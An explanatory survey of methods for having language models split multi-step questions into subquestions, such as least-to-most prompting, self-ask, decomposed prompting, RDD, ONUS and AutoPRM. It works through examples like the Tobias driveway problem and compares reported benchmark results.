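# Automatic question decomposition: splitting problems into subquestions of a chosen size for language-model reasoning

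## What splitting a question into subquestions involves

Question decomposition is a way to get a language model to answer a question that takes several steps. A model first writes subquestions, which are smaller questions whose answers help to answer the original one. The same model or another one then answers them, and the last step combines the answers. The set or sequence of subquestions is called the decomposition, and it is automatic when a model rather than a person writes it. Researchers have tried the technique mostly on arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics, and factual questions that require several pieces of knowledge.

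### A worked example

Tobias buys a pair of shoes for $95 and has $15 left. His money came from three monthly allowances of $5, from mowing 4 lawns at $15 each, and from shovelling driveways at $7 each. How many driveways did he shovel?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPRM*, use this problem to show the prompt with which their system, a language model trained both to write subquestions and to answer them, splits a question. They print five subquestions without answers, and with the names John and Tim where Tobias should stand. With the name put right and the working filled in, the decomposition runs:

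| | Subquestion | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much money did Tobias save up in total? | 95 + 15 | $110 |
| 2 | How much did he save from his allowance? | 3 × 5 | $15 |
| 3 | How much did he earn from mowing lawns? | 4 × 15 | $60 |
| 4 | How much did he earn from shovelling driveways? | 110 − 15 − 60 | $35 |
| 5 | How many driveways did he shovel? | 35 ÷ 7 | 5 |

The total, the allowance and the mowing money do not depend on one another, so a model can work them out in any order. Calculating the shovelling money requires all three figures. The last subquestion repeats the original question, which now takes only a division to answer.

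The usual alternative is chain-of-thought: reasoning written out step by step before the answer, normally in one pass. In that form the same solution reads:

> Tobias had $95 + $15 = $110 before he paid for the shoes. His allowance brought in 3 × $5 = $15 and mowing brought in 4 × $15 = $60. That leaves $110 − $15 − $60 = $35 from shovelling. At $7 a driveway, he shovelled 5.

The arithmetic has not changed, but no sentence announces in advance what it is meant to find.

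A coarser decomposition between these two might have just two subquestions: how much did Tobias earn from shovelling (95 + 15 − 3 × 5 − 4 × 15 = $35), and how many driveways does that make (35 ÷ 7 = 5)? The first subquestion contains five of the six arithmetic operations, so answering it takes a small chain of thought. Granularity describes how finely a question is split, from a few large subquestions (coarse) to many small ones (fine). AutoPRM expresses it as a number, ε, from 0 (one undivided solution) to 1 (a subquestion for every step).

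Published examples show models getting this easy problem wrong. *RCOT* (2023) reproduces a chain of thought that leaves out the $15 of change. It sets 75 + 7x − 95 equal to zero, gets about 2.85 driveways and rounds up to 3. In an example from *Multi-Layer GRPO* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model first settles on 7 driveways, which bring in $49, with $1 left over. The printed example omits the middle of the solution, but the numbers are consistent with leaving out the allowance, which would make the driveway earnings $110 − $60 = $50.

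Both errors occur at steps that have their own subquestions in the five-part split, one at the total and the other at the allowance. A model working through the subquestions might still have made them, since it can answer "how much did he save up in total?" with $95 as easily as it can drop $15 from an equation. But the wrong figure would then be a separate answer to a stated question, where someone could check it.

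Ding and colleagues' model did recover, reaching 5 when given its own first solution and an added question about where it might have gone wrong. They had trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Reasoning models are trained, usually by this method, to reason at length before they answer; OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024 was an early and well-known example. These models can go back over earlier steps within a single long answer, so anyone arguing for explicit subquestions has to take them into account.

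### A subquestion is not the same as a step

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write chains of thought by putting eight worked solutions into the prompt. This more than doubled accuracy on grade-school word problems for the largest models they tested. To test whether the written steps caused the improvement, they had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps, or give its reasoning only after its answer. In both cases it did about as well as a model that answered at once. Chain-of-thought has since become a standard way of prompting (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

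Wei and colleagues write that their method lets a model decompose a problem into intermediate steps. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigate through Enigmatic Labyrinth A Survey of Chain of Thought Reasoning*, write that plain chain-of-thought does not explicitly decompose questions. The two statements are compatible because a model can work through intermediate steps without splitting the question into subquestions.

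A step is any move towards the solution. Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, define a "thought" about as broadly: it can be a statement, a plan or a passage of text. A chain-of-thought solution to the Tobias problem in their survey begins by letting D stand for the number of driveways. That is a good step, but it answers no question and cannot be right or wrong by itself. A subquestion specifies what to find, and its answer can be wrong even if every other step is right.

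A solution can also include both subquestions and steps. OpenAI's *Grade School Math* (2021), a public set of word problems, includes a "Socratic" version in which a model-written subquestion precedes each step of the solution. In one problem, a carnival booth makes $50 a day from popcorn and three times as much from cotton candy. The ordinary solution begins by multiplying 50 by 3. The Socratic version leaves that line unchanged and adds a question before it about how much the booth made each day from cotton candy.

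In algebra, the distinction between subquestions and instructions is less clear. Chen and colleagues collected some of their training data with a prompt for "subquestions(subinstructions)", and the prompt's first example contains entries such as "Take out a factor of n!". An instruction like that may be the natural unit for rearranging an equation, but it leaves out what the result is for, so it is harder to judge whether the result helps.

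### The separate jobs

The decomposer is the model, or the role a model plays, that writes the subquestions. It sees the problem but not the solution. For Tobias it can write all five subquestions at the start, but this isn't possible when one depends on the answer to another. Another of Chen and colleagues' prompts splits the question of whether the newsreaders on Rede Globo speak Chinese. The first subquestion is which country the network belongs to, and the next is what the official language of Brazil is, which can't be written until the first is answered. In *MoNaCo* (2025), a collection of questions that each need dozens of documents, later subquestions have gaps that are filled with earlier answers. Chu and colleagues warn that a badly placed division may be worse than none.

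Splitting a question also requires choosing the size of the subquestions. Smaller ones are easier to answer individually, but there are more of them to get right, and each contains less of the whole problem. Chen and colleagues list this partial view as one weakness of their solver before its final training.

The solver is the model, or the role, that answers the subquestions. Its context may include the original question and all earlier answers, or it may work in a fresh context without the original question, which is called factored answering. The Tobias subquestions, as written, would fail under factored answering. For example, "How much did he save from his allowance?" includes neither the three months nor the $5, so the decomposer would have to add those facts.

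In the Tobias problem, the last two subquestions combine the earlier answers, so no separate step is needed. In other problems, a solver can answer every subquestion correctly and still make a mistake when combining the answers. Chen and colleagues give an example in which Steve has a quarter, two nickels and three pennies, and wants to know how many different prices he can pay exactly. The subquestions give 2 choices for quarters, 3 for nickels and 4 for pennies. Multiplying these gives 24, but the answer is 23 because one of the combinations uses no coins.

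A solution can be checked by its final answer or step by step. A verifier is a model trained to judge whether an answer or a step is correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained theirs on whole solutions, marked correct if they reached the right final answer. This is called outcome supervision. It would mark "3 driveways" wrong without showing that the error began with the total. Process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step, so it can show where the error began. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that outcome labels also mark some solutions correct when bad reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Such solutions seem to be uncommon on easy problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in the right answer and found two that reached it by coincidence.

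Telling a model to recheck its answer is unreliable. When Ding and colleagues had a model without their reinforcement learning do a further round of self-correction, its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 77.9 to 71.1 per cent, because it changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

### Splitting and searching

Sampling several solutions to the same problem differs from dividing the problem, though both produce a lot of intermediate text. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the simplest version, called self-consistency. The model writes several chains of thought for one question, with some randomness so that they differ, and the method picks the most common final answer. If four chains for the Tobias problem ended in 5, 3, 5 and 7, the result would be 5.

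Wang and colleagues used 40 chains per question to raise the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on grade-school problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the correct answer can still win the vote even if a model reaches it only 30 per cent of the time, provided its wrong answers differ from one another. If most of them share one mistake, such as forgetting the $15, voting makes that mistake more likely to be the final answer.

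*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also describes a search method, which compares possible next steps and can abandon a line of reasoning partway.

Unlike generating alternative solutions, where one good solution is enough, decomposition requires an answer to every subquestion, and one wrong answer can make the final result wrong. If a solver gets each of five subquestions right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent and never caught, it gets all five right about 77 per cent of the time. A system can combine the two methods, for instance by sampling several answers to each subquestion and keeping the best.

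### The tests

Four collections of questions supply most of the evidence about these methods.

The Tobias problem comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues built. People wrote the problems and their solutions, and each solution takes between 2 and 8 steps of basic arithmetic.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 high-school competition problems covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.

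StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions whose wording does not reveal the steps needed to answer them. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021) introduced the dataset, and to answer the question in its title, one must think to ask when Aristotle lived and when the laptop appeared. The questions come with human-written decompositions, and *Rethinking with Retrieval* (2023) reports an average of 2.93 reasoning steps per question.

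HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia. Answering them requires combining facts from more than one document, and the dataset marks the sentences that contain those facts.

The two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH, are no longer hard for good models. Ding and colleagues' system, built on a model with only 7 billion parameters, scored 95.6 per cent on GSM8K and 90.4 per cent on a 500-problem portion of MATH. Older results on these sets are still useful for comparing methods on the same model, but they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

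### Why not have people write the subquestions?

People can split questions by hand, and some datasets rely on their work. *Break It Down* (2020) collected decompositions of questions from ten existing datasets. Crowdworkers earned $0.40 for each question they split, or about $12 an hour, which works out to about two minutes a question. At the same rate, splitting the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K would cost $3,000, which is not prohibitive.

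Having people decompose questions takes more than wages. Workers on *Break It Down* had to study the instructions and decompose ten practice questions, and experts reviewed more than 9,000 of the annotations. *MoNaCo* paid 24 people $0.90 per question to write questions, but gave the decomposing to four expert workers who already knew the notation, at $0.50 a question. Even fewer people can decompose competition mathematics problems, since a person who cannot solve a problem will struggle to split it well. Subquestions written at one granularity also have to be merged or rewritten for a user who wants another.

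## Getting subquestions by prompting alone

Language models imitate worked examples in their prompts. If a person splits a few problems by hand and puts them before a new question, the model can often split that question the same way, without retraining. Four methods from 2022 rely on this, but they differ in when the model writes each subquestion and in what answers it.

### Listing every subquestion first

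Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide the work into two stages. The model first lists all the subquestions. It then answers them in order, and each answer joins the prompt for the next one. For the Tobias problem, the two prompts would look roughly like this:

> *To split:* (worked examples of problems and their subquestions) Tobias buys a pair of shoes for $95 … How many driveways did he shovel? List the subquestions to answer first.

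The solving prompt runs once per subquestion. It contains worked examples of solutions, the facts about Tobias, the subquestions answered so far with their answers, and finally the current subquestion, such as "How much did he earn from mowing lawns?"

The original question always comes last in the list, after the answers it depends on.

People contribute only the examples, and may need very few. One of the prompts for GSM8K combines both stages and contains a single example, a two-step problem about apples. Other tasks took more examples. For SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "run left and walk" into sequences of actions, Zhou and colleagues wrote eight examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them.

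The main results for least-to-most prompting come from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family. On the SCAN commands with the longest action sequences, it got 99.7 per cent right with least-to-most prompting and 16.2 per cent with chain-of-thought. On GSM8K the scores were 62.4 and 60.9 per cent. Most of that gain came from problems with five or more steps, and on two-step problems chain-of-thought scored slightly higher.

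SCAN commands can be split by rule, because a command like "look opposite right thrice after walk" already contains its parts and the model only has to cut in the right places. Word problems don't spell out their parts this way. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had missed once someone gave it a good decomposition, which suggests that splitting was the hard part. They also found that examples from one domain don't work well in another. A prompt containing split word problems does little to help a model split a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so someone has to write new examples for each kind of question.

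### Asking the next question after each answer

Some subquestions, like the earlier one about Brazil's official language, have to wait for the answer to another subquestion. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) discusses a question about where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed. The question doesn't mention the album's performer, Kevin Drew, or Toronto, where he formed his band, Broken Social Scene. The buses there leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal.

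Dua, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions*, deal with this by alternating between two prompts. One of their examples asks, about a report of an American football game, who kicked the longest field goal in the first half. After the first answer, the prompts would run roughly:

The prompt for getting the next subquestion starts with examples of partly split questions, each with its next subquestion. The game report follows, and then the text "Who kicked the longest field goal in the first half? Known so far: the field goals were of 12, 42 and 33 yards. What should we ask next?"

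> *To answer:* (examples of simple questions with answers) (the report) Which is the largest of 12, 42 and 33?

The loop ends when the model writes that it has no more questions and gives a final answer. The answering prompt includes the report but leaves out the original question, so this is a form of factored answering.

Separate prompts can also use different examples. At each turn, a program retrieves the stored examples most similar to the current question, so a useful example for a simple subquestion can come from a quite different complex question.

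Dua and colleagues' method takes more human work than least-to-most prompting. They manually split 300 questions from DROP, a dataset in which answering questions about short passages often requires counting, sorting or arithmetic. Only six examples fit into a prompt at once. They also wrote templates that turned Wikipedia tables into about 141,000 artificial questions with decompositions.

With both sources of examples, GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters, scored 31.9 on DROP, against 27.6 for chain-of-thought. Scores are out of 100 and measure overlap with the correct answer. Part of the gain came from a calculator, which answered any subquestion it could parse as arithmetic. When the model did the arithmetic itself, it scored 29.9. A different model trained on the same kind of data scored 51.3, though that goes beyond prompting.

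Self-ask, which Press and colleagues introduced the same year, puts the whole exchange into a single text. In outline:

> (a few questions answered in this style) The performer of *Darlings* formed in a certain city. Which station there do Greyhound buses use? Follow-up: who recorded *Darlings*? Kevin Drew. Follow-up: where did Kevin Drew form his band? Toronto. Follow-up:

The model continues asking and answering subquestions until it can answer the original question. According to the survey *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* (2025), the method narrows the "compositionality gap", the cases where a model can answer every subquestion correctly but still gets the whole question wrong. People again supply a few worked examples. Because asking and answering share one prompt, the examples can't be chosen separately for each task.

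### Sending each subquestion to its own solver

In the methods so far, one model answers nearly everything. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, have the decomposer label each subquestion with the name of a handler. A handler can be another prompt with its own examples, a second decomposer, or ordinary software such as a search index. A controlling program sends the subquestion to the handler, adds the answer to the decomposer's prompt and asks for the next subquestion. An example in the decomposer's prompt might read:

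> Join the first letters of the words in "Ada Lovelace". *Split:* what are the words in "Ada Lovelace"? Ada, Lovelace. *Letter, for each word:* what is its first letter? A, L. *Join:* put A and L together. AL. *Finished.*

Khot and colleagues used text-davinci-002 for this task, and it had trouble finding a letter at a given position in a word. They split that subtask too. One handler lists the letters with their positions, and another picks the entry at the right position.

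A decomposer can also call itself. To reverse a long list, it halves the list, reverses each half by the same method and joins the results in the opposite order. It stops halving at lists of three words, which the model can reverse reliably with a short chain of thought.

On the letter task, the method's accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent as the lists grew from three words in the examples to five in the tests, while chain-of-thought got worse. Khot and colleagues also wrote a chain-of-thought prompt that spelled out the same procedure, including the letter positions. It did worse than the separate prompts, so the gain didn't come just from describing a better procedure.

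The results on factual questions were more mixed. With Codex, another OpenAI model of the time, splitting the question before searching beat a single search with the whole question on two datasets but only matched it on HotpotQA. The paper also reports a rise from 36 to 50.6 per cent on GSM8K, but the model did not split those word problems. The second prompt only extracted the final number from an ordinary chain of thought.

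People wrote decompositions and chains of thought for 20 factual questions, and each prompt used 15 of these. Every handler that is a prompt also needs examples. Someone must also choose the handlers, which determines much of the decomposition before the model receives a question.

### Subproblems that form a graph

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, try to remove the examples that are specific to a task. Their method, RDD for short, uses one prompt to split a problem, one to solve a problem that is small enough, and one to merge the answers. The splitting prompt casts the model as a manager:

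> (worked examples from other kinds of problem) You have three workers, who will see only the text you send them. If one worker could solve the problem, reply that it needs no splitting. Otherwise, give each worker a labelled subproblem. Where a subproblem needs another worker's answer, put the label of that worker's subproblem in braces.

For the Greyhound question, the model might write:

> P-1: Who recorded the album *Darlings*?
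>
> P-2: In which city did {P-1} form a band?
>
> P-3: Where do Greyhound buses leave from in {P-2}?

Each label in braces is a dependency. Arrows drawn from every subproblem to those that need its answer form a directed acyclic graph, in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. The graph here is a single line, but the graph for the Tobias problem would branch, so three workers could find the total, the allowance and the mowing money at the same time.

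A scheduling program works through the graph and sends each subproblem back to the splitting prompt, which may divide it again. If a subproblem depends on another that hasn't been answered, the program first gets that answer and substitutes it for the label. Once nothing needs splitting, the model solves the smallest problems, and the merging prompt combines their answers level by level to answer the original question.

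People still write five to eight examples for each RDD prompt, but they can reuse one set for new kinds of problems. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues left the tested tasks out of this general set, but some of its examples are similar to them. In one, the model has to find the longest word in a long list by dividing it into shorter lists, which also works well for the first test task below.

The tests used Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. In one task, the model had to pick the letter at a given position from each word in a list and join the letters. In the other, it had to replace each word with its length and reverse the order. RDD was compared with chain-of-thought with self-consistency, sampled enough times to use similar computing power. With the general examples, RDD did worse than chain-of-thought on short lists but overtook it between 10 and 20 words on the letter task and between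 5 and 7 words on the reversal task.

RDD led on long lists, but its accuracy on the letter task fell from 93 per cent at five words to 42 at 50 and 11 at 90. With examples of the task itself, it scored 45 per cent at 90 words. At 90 words with general examples, the model split every problem correctly, solved 90 per cent of the small ones and merged correctly 81 per cent of the time. But one list needs many such steps, so the errors add up.

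The paper states a necessary condition for splitting to help. Let *d* be the probability of splitting a problem correctly, *m* the probability of merging the answers correctly, and *u* the probability of solving the problem whole. Splitting can only help if

*d* × *m* > *u*.

This is because the subproblems must also be solved correctly, and multiplying the left-hand side by their probabilities of success can only make it smaller. By the same argument, every subproblem must be easier than the original. In practice there is one exception, because the merging prompt lets the model correct mistakes in the answers it receives, and the model sometimes ignores bad answers and solves the whole problem directly.

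RDD was also faster in these tests, taking 5.8 hours for 100 lists of 90 words, while the comparison method took 21.3 hours. The 21.3 hours include all the repeated samples for self-consistency, and the paper acknowledges that a single chain of thought would have been quicker.

### Planning ahead or asking one question at a time

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes up-front splitting as {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ} = *G*(*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the original problem and *G* is the model acting as decomposer. It writes one-at-a-time splitting as *p*ᵢ = *G*(*p*₀, *p*₁, *a*₁, …, *p*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ₋₁), where each *a* is the answer to an earlier subquestion. In one-at-a-time splitting, the decomposer receives earlier answers as input, but it has to run again for every subquestion.

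The procedures imply the following numbers of model calls for a question with five subquestions, without repeated sampling:

| Method | When the model writes subquestions | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most | All at the start | 6, or 1 with a combined prompt |
| Self-ask | One at a time, within one text | 1, or more if a search engine supplies the answers |
| Successive prompting | One at a time | 11 |
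| Decomposed prompting | One at a time | 11, or more if a handler splits its subquestion again |
| RDD, splitting once | All those at one level together | Up to 12 |

Successive prompting uses five model calls to ask subquestions, five to answer them and one to finish. When software answers a subquestion, one fewer call is needed. RDD uses a lot of compute on small problems because it checks whether each subproblem needs splitting again.

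Subquestions can be planned in advance even when one depends on another's answer. If only a value is missing, a label can hold its place, as in RDD. Planning fails when an earlier answer changes which question should come next. "The performer of *Darlings* formed" suggests that the performer is a band, so a plan might include the question of where the performer formed. But the performer is one man, so the next question should be about his band, and this becomes clear only once he has been identified.

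Kang and Li found errors of this sort in LogicRAG, a system that plans its subquestions and searches for documents to answer them. When asked about the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme, LogicRAG planned a subquestion about the composer's label but none to identify the guitarist. When a system instead asks one question at a time, the typical failure is that the model loses track of something it has already found as the prompt fills up with passages and earlier reasoning.

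They also ran LogicRAG and self-ask on the same 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, using gpt-4o-mini and the newer Qwen3.6. On MuSiQue, whose questions have the longest chains of facts, self-ask with gpt-4o-mini retrieved every necessary passage for 41 per cent of three-step questions, compared with 19 per cent for LogicRAG. But self-ask read 2,590 words of passages per question, while LogicRAG read 750, and their accuracy was almost the same, at 50.0 and 49.5 per cent. Across all three datasets and both models, each method won three of the six comparisons.

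Kang and Li's system asks one question at a time and writes each so that it makes sense without the others. It scored 62.9 per cent on MuSiQue with gpt-4o-mini, the best of the 14 systems they compared. It also uses a second, specially trained model to discard irrelevant passages, so the score isn't due only to asking questions one at a time.

Planning did better on factual questions in another comparison. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on gpt-4o-mini without external tools. On HotpotQA, a method that plans a graph of subtasks scored 65.2, while ReAct, which chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, scored 53.3. This is plausibly because, without a search engine, answering a subtask gives the model little information it didn't already have when planning. On programming problems, ReAct scored 89.9 and the planning method 84.3. The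 planning method also used about four times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as methods that solve the whole problem in one model call.

One-at-a-time splitting can also lose sight of the whole. *Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (2025) makes this criticism for planning tasks with several constraints, where early subtasks may conflict with later ones. Someone planning a trip day by day might spend the budget before the last day. (Confusingly, the paper puts least-to-most among the one-at-a-time methods, apparently because it solves the subquestions in turn.)

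For arithmetic like the Tobias problem, then, there is little reason to call the decomposer again after every answer. Doing so makes the most sense when a search or another tool adds facts the model didn't have at the start.

### Splitting without examples

In 2022 Khot and colleagues still used models of GPT-3's size as decomposers, even when a smaller model answered the subquestions, because only the large ones reliably kept to the required format. Current models usually need no examples, and a short instruction is enough:

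> (the problem) Split this into subquestions whose answers together solve it. Write only the subquestions, one per line, and don't answer them yet.

*RL of Thoughts* (2025) uses an instruction of this kind. The model then solves the subtasks in order, with earlier results in the prompt, and summarises the outcome. The instruction can also constrain the subquestions. In *EMIR²* (2026), a system that retrieves information from stored memories, the instruction specifies two to four subquestions that don't duplicate one another or repeat the original. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an equally simple prompt but also trains the decomposer.

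A model can sometimes split a problem without being asked for a list of subquestions. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out, though it warns that doing this in one exchange uses a lot of tokens. Reasoning models often split problems without any such instruction. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences in model reasoning into categories, one of which is for sentences that divide the task into smaller steps. A separate decomposition prompt is still useful when a program has to send the subquestions to different solvers.

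Liu and colleagues found that small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, often produced plans in a format their program couldn't use. Versions trained on the outputs of a reasoning model did better at those sizes but worse at 14 billion. Enlarging the solver improved accuracy on MATH more than enlarging the decomposer did, and Liu and colleagues recommend pairing a strong solver with a decomposer that only needs to be able to follow instructions.

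Without examples, the model also has less guidance on how to split a question well. It may leave out a necessary subquestion or add an irrelevant one, as *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) warns, and it may split a question unnecessarily. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that splitting complex questions improves search results without extra training, but that splitting an already precise query can bring in irrelevant material. Several systems therefore check whether a split is needed. RDD's prompt lets the model leave a problem whole, and Kang and Li use their second model to judge whether a single search has already found enough to answer the question.

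## Training a model to write subquestions without human labels

Training can give a model guidance that a bare instruction lacks, but ordinary supervised training requires questions paired with good decompositions, and people have written few of these pairs. Researchers have used five substitutes: they have collected unpaired questions from datasets and the web, kept machine-written subquestions that existing models answer as expected, turned worked solutions into subquestions, trained models to copy a stronger model's decompositions, and rewarded models when their subquestions lead to a correct answer.

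"Without human labels" usually means that no human wrote the subquestions in the training data. People may still have written the answers, the solutions or a set of rules, and methods differ a good deal in how much of this human-written material they need.

### Learning from unpaired questions

In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) trained a model to split hard questions into simpler ones without examples linking the two. One such hard question is "What profession do H. L. Mencken and Albert Camus have in common?" A system that looks up one fact at a time will struggle with it because the answer is spread over two articles. The web has millions of simpler questions, many of them about people's professions, but nothing links them to the hard one.

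They started with 90,000 hard questions, from HotpotQA, and 130,000 simple ones, from SQuAD 2, a dataset of questions about single paragraphs. A classifier then found similar questions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which brought the collections to 2.4 million and 10.1 million. For each hard question *q*, a program looked for two simple questions, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that resemble *q* but not each other. It turned every question into a vector of length 1 and looked for the pair with the highest value of

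*v*(*q*) · *v*(*s*₁) + *v*(*q*) · *v*(*s*₂) − *v*(*s*₁) · *v*(*s*₂).

Each product measures the similarity of two questions, and the last term makes the program less likely to choose the same question twice in different words. Comparing every pair among ten million questions would take too long, so the program searched only the 1,000 simple questions closest to *q*.

The pairs it found were poor decompositions, often about the wrong people or places. The final model, ONUS, therefore ignores which pair belongs to which hard question. It borrows a technique for translating between two languages without any translated texts, with hard questions as one language and pairs of simple questions as the other. Training consists of two exercises:

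- **Denoising.** A program masks, drops and shuffles some of the words in a text, and the model restores the original. This teaches the model what each kind of text looks like.
- **Back-translation.** The model writes a hard question to fit a pair of simple ones, and then learns to recover the pair from the hard question it wrote. It also does this in the other direction. A model that changed "Camus" to "Sartre" on the way out could not get "Camus" back, so the exercise teaches it to keep names.

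To test ONUS, Perez and colleagues had an existing model answer the subquestions. Another model, trained on HotpotQA's answers, then received the original question, the subquestions and the sentences containing the sub-answers. The score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 77.0 without decomposition to 80.1. On a version of HotpotQA with deliberately misleading paragraphs, it rose from 65.2 to 76.2. Decompositions from DecompRC, an earlier system that relied on human-written examples and hand-made rules, gave scores of 79.8 and 76.3 on the same two tests.

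So ONUS did about as well without the human examples, but it is less clear that the model had learned to decompose questions. When Perez and colleagues replaced the retrieved pairs with random simple questions, the score on the ordinary version fell only to 79.8. When they gave the last model the retrieved sentences but not the subquestions, it scored 80.2. The subquestions seem to have worked mainly as search queries. For "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?", ONUS wrote subquestions about who Annie Morton is and when Terry Richardson was born. Those are sensible searches, although the second found a footballer born in 1999, who is probably the wrong Terry Richardson. ONUS also writes two subquestions for every question, which would be too few to cover each step of the Tobias problem separately.

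### Keeping subquestions that existing models can answer

*Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020), which came two years before decomposed prompting, starts from the solvers that will answer the subquestions. Its system, ModularQA, has two solvers, a model trained on SQuAD 2 and a calculator that can subtract, compare, and take a percentage from 100. A subquestion is useful only if one of them can answer it.

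One of their examples comes from DROP. A passage reports that the services sector shrank in 2002 and rebounded in 2003, and the question is how many years the rebound took. The dataset gives the answer, 1, but no subquestions. ModularQA's training data for this question comes from four steps:

1. A hand-written rule recognises a question about a difference and searches the passage for two numbers that differ by 1. It finds 2003 and 2002, which become the expected sub-answers.
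2. A question-writing model receives the passage, one expected sub-answer and some keywords from the original question. It has learned from SQuAD 2 to write questions that fit such hints, and here it writes "In what year did the services sector rebound?" and "When did the services sector start to take a dip?"
3. A program puts each subquestion to the SQuAD model and discards it unless the reply overlaps with the expected sub-answer.
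4. The calculator subtracts 2002 from 2003, and the whole chain becomes a training example.

The decomposer learns from these chains to write one subquestion at a time, using the earlier answers, and to choose a solver for it. A decomposer that could only cut the original question into pieces would not have produced a subquestion about "start to take a dip", because that phrase doesn't appear in the question.

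The rules cover five types of question. They produced hints for 89 per cent of the questions, but chains that reached the right answer for only 50 per cent. The trained decomposer wrote chains for every question, and 81 per cent of those chains reached the right answer, so it had learned something more general than the rules used to make its training data.

ModularQA could attempt only about 19 per cent of DROP's training questions, since the rest fall outside the five types. On test questions of those types it scored 87.9, while a specialised model that answers directly scored 91.6. With a fifth of the training data, ModularQA scored higher, 87.0 to 85.4. On HotpotQA it scored 61.8, below DecompRC's 70.3. Khot and colleagues suspect that other systems benefit from shortcuts in that dataset, but they also traced 65 per cent of ModularQA's errors there to subquestions with several answers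 or a yes-or-no answer, which its solvers can't handle.

Adding a solver for yes-or-no questions would not be enough, because the check in step 3 works badly for them. When a subquestion has fewer possible answers, a correct answer is weaker evidence that it was the right question to ask. An irrelevant question about the services sector is much more likely to have the answer "yes" than the answer 2003.

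### Turning worked solutions into subquestions

A worked solution already divides a problem into parts. In one GSM8K problem, Lana brews 27 cups of tea in three rows. Fifteen are cinnamon, and the rest are half chamomile and half mint, with the same number of each kind in every row. How many cups of mint tea are in each row? The solution has three sentences: 27 − 15 = 12 cups are chamomile or mint, 12 ÷ 2 = 6 are mint, and 6 ÷ 3 = 2 are in each row. Turning each sentence into a subquestion only requires asking what it calculates.

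Chen and colleagues built AutoPRM's training data on that idea. They treat every sentence of a reference solution as a sub-answer and find a subquestion to go with it:

1. For a small subset of the problems, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, writes the subquestions. The prompt tells it to restate the facts that the sentence uses, leave out the others, and then ask a question that the sentence answers.
2. An open model such as LLaMA-2 learns from these examples. Chen and colleagues name it the subquestion collection model.
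3. The collection model writes subquestions for the rest of the training set.
4. The decomposer trains on the result. It sees each problem without the solution, as it will when it meets a new one.

The collection model has much the easier job. It reads "12 ÷ 2 = 6 cups of mint tea" and writes a question about the number of cups of mint tea, whereas the decomposer has to anticipate that someone will need that number. The decomposer's part of the training loss is

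*L* = − Σᵢ Σₜ log *P*(*q*ᵢ,ₜ | *q*ᵢ,₁, …, *q*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁, *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the *i*-th problem and *q*ᵢ,ₜ is its *t*-th subquestion. *P* is the probability that the model gives to this subquestion after reading the problem and the subquestions before it. A subquestion with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.3, so training pushes the model towards the subquestions in the data.

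The formula contains no sub-answers, so AutoPRM's decomposer plans the whole list in advance, as in least-to-most prompting. The formula also treats the reference solution's split as the only correct one. For the Tobias problem, a model more likely to ask about the mowing money before the allowance would have a higher loss, although either order works.

A second term in the loss trains the same model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters in the experiments, to answer the subquestions as well. Chen and colleagues worry that a model trained only to split problems would overfit and fail to account for the reasoning that the subquestions are meant to support. The remaining stages of AutoPRM train a verifier on the sub-answers and use it in reinforcement learning to improve the solver. The verifier scores answers, so no part of the training rewards a subquestion for being useful. Some subquestions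 are not useful because some sentences in a solution add little, which is one reason for the granularity parameter ε.

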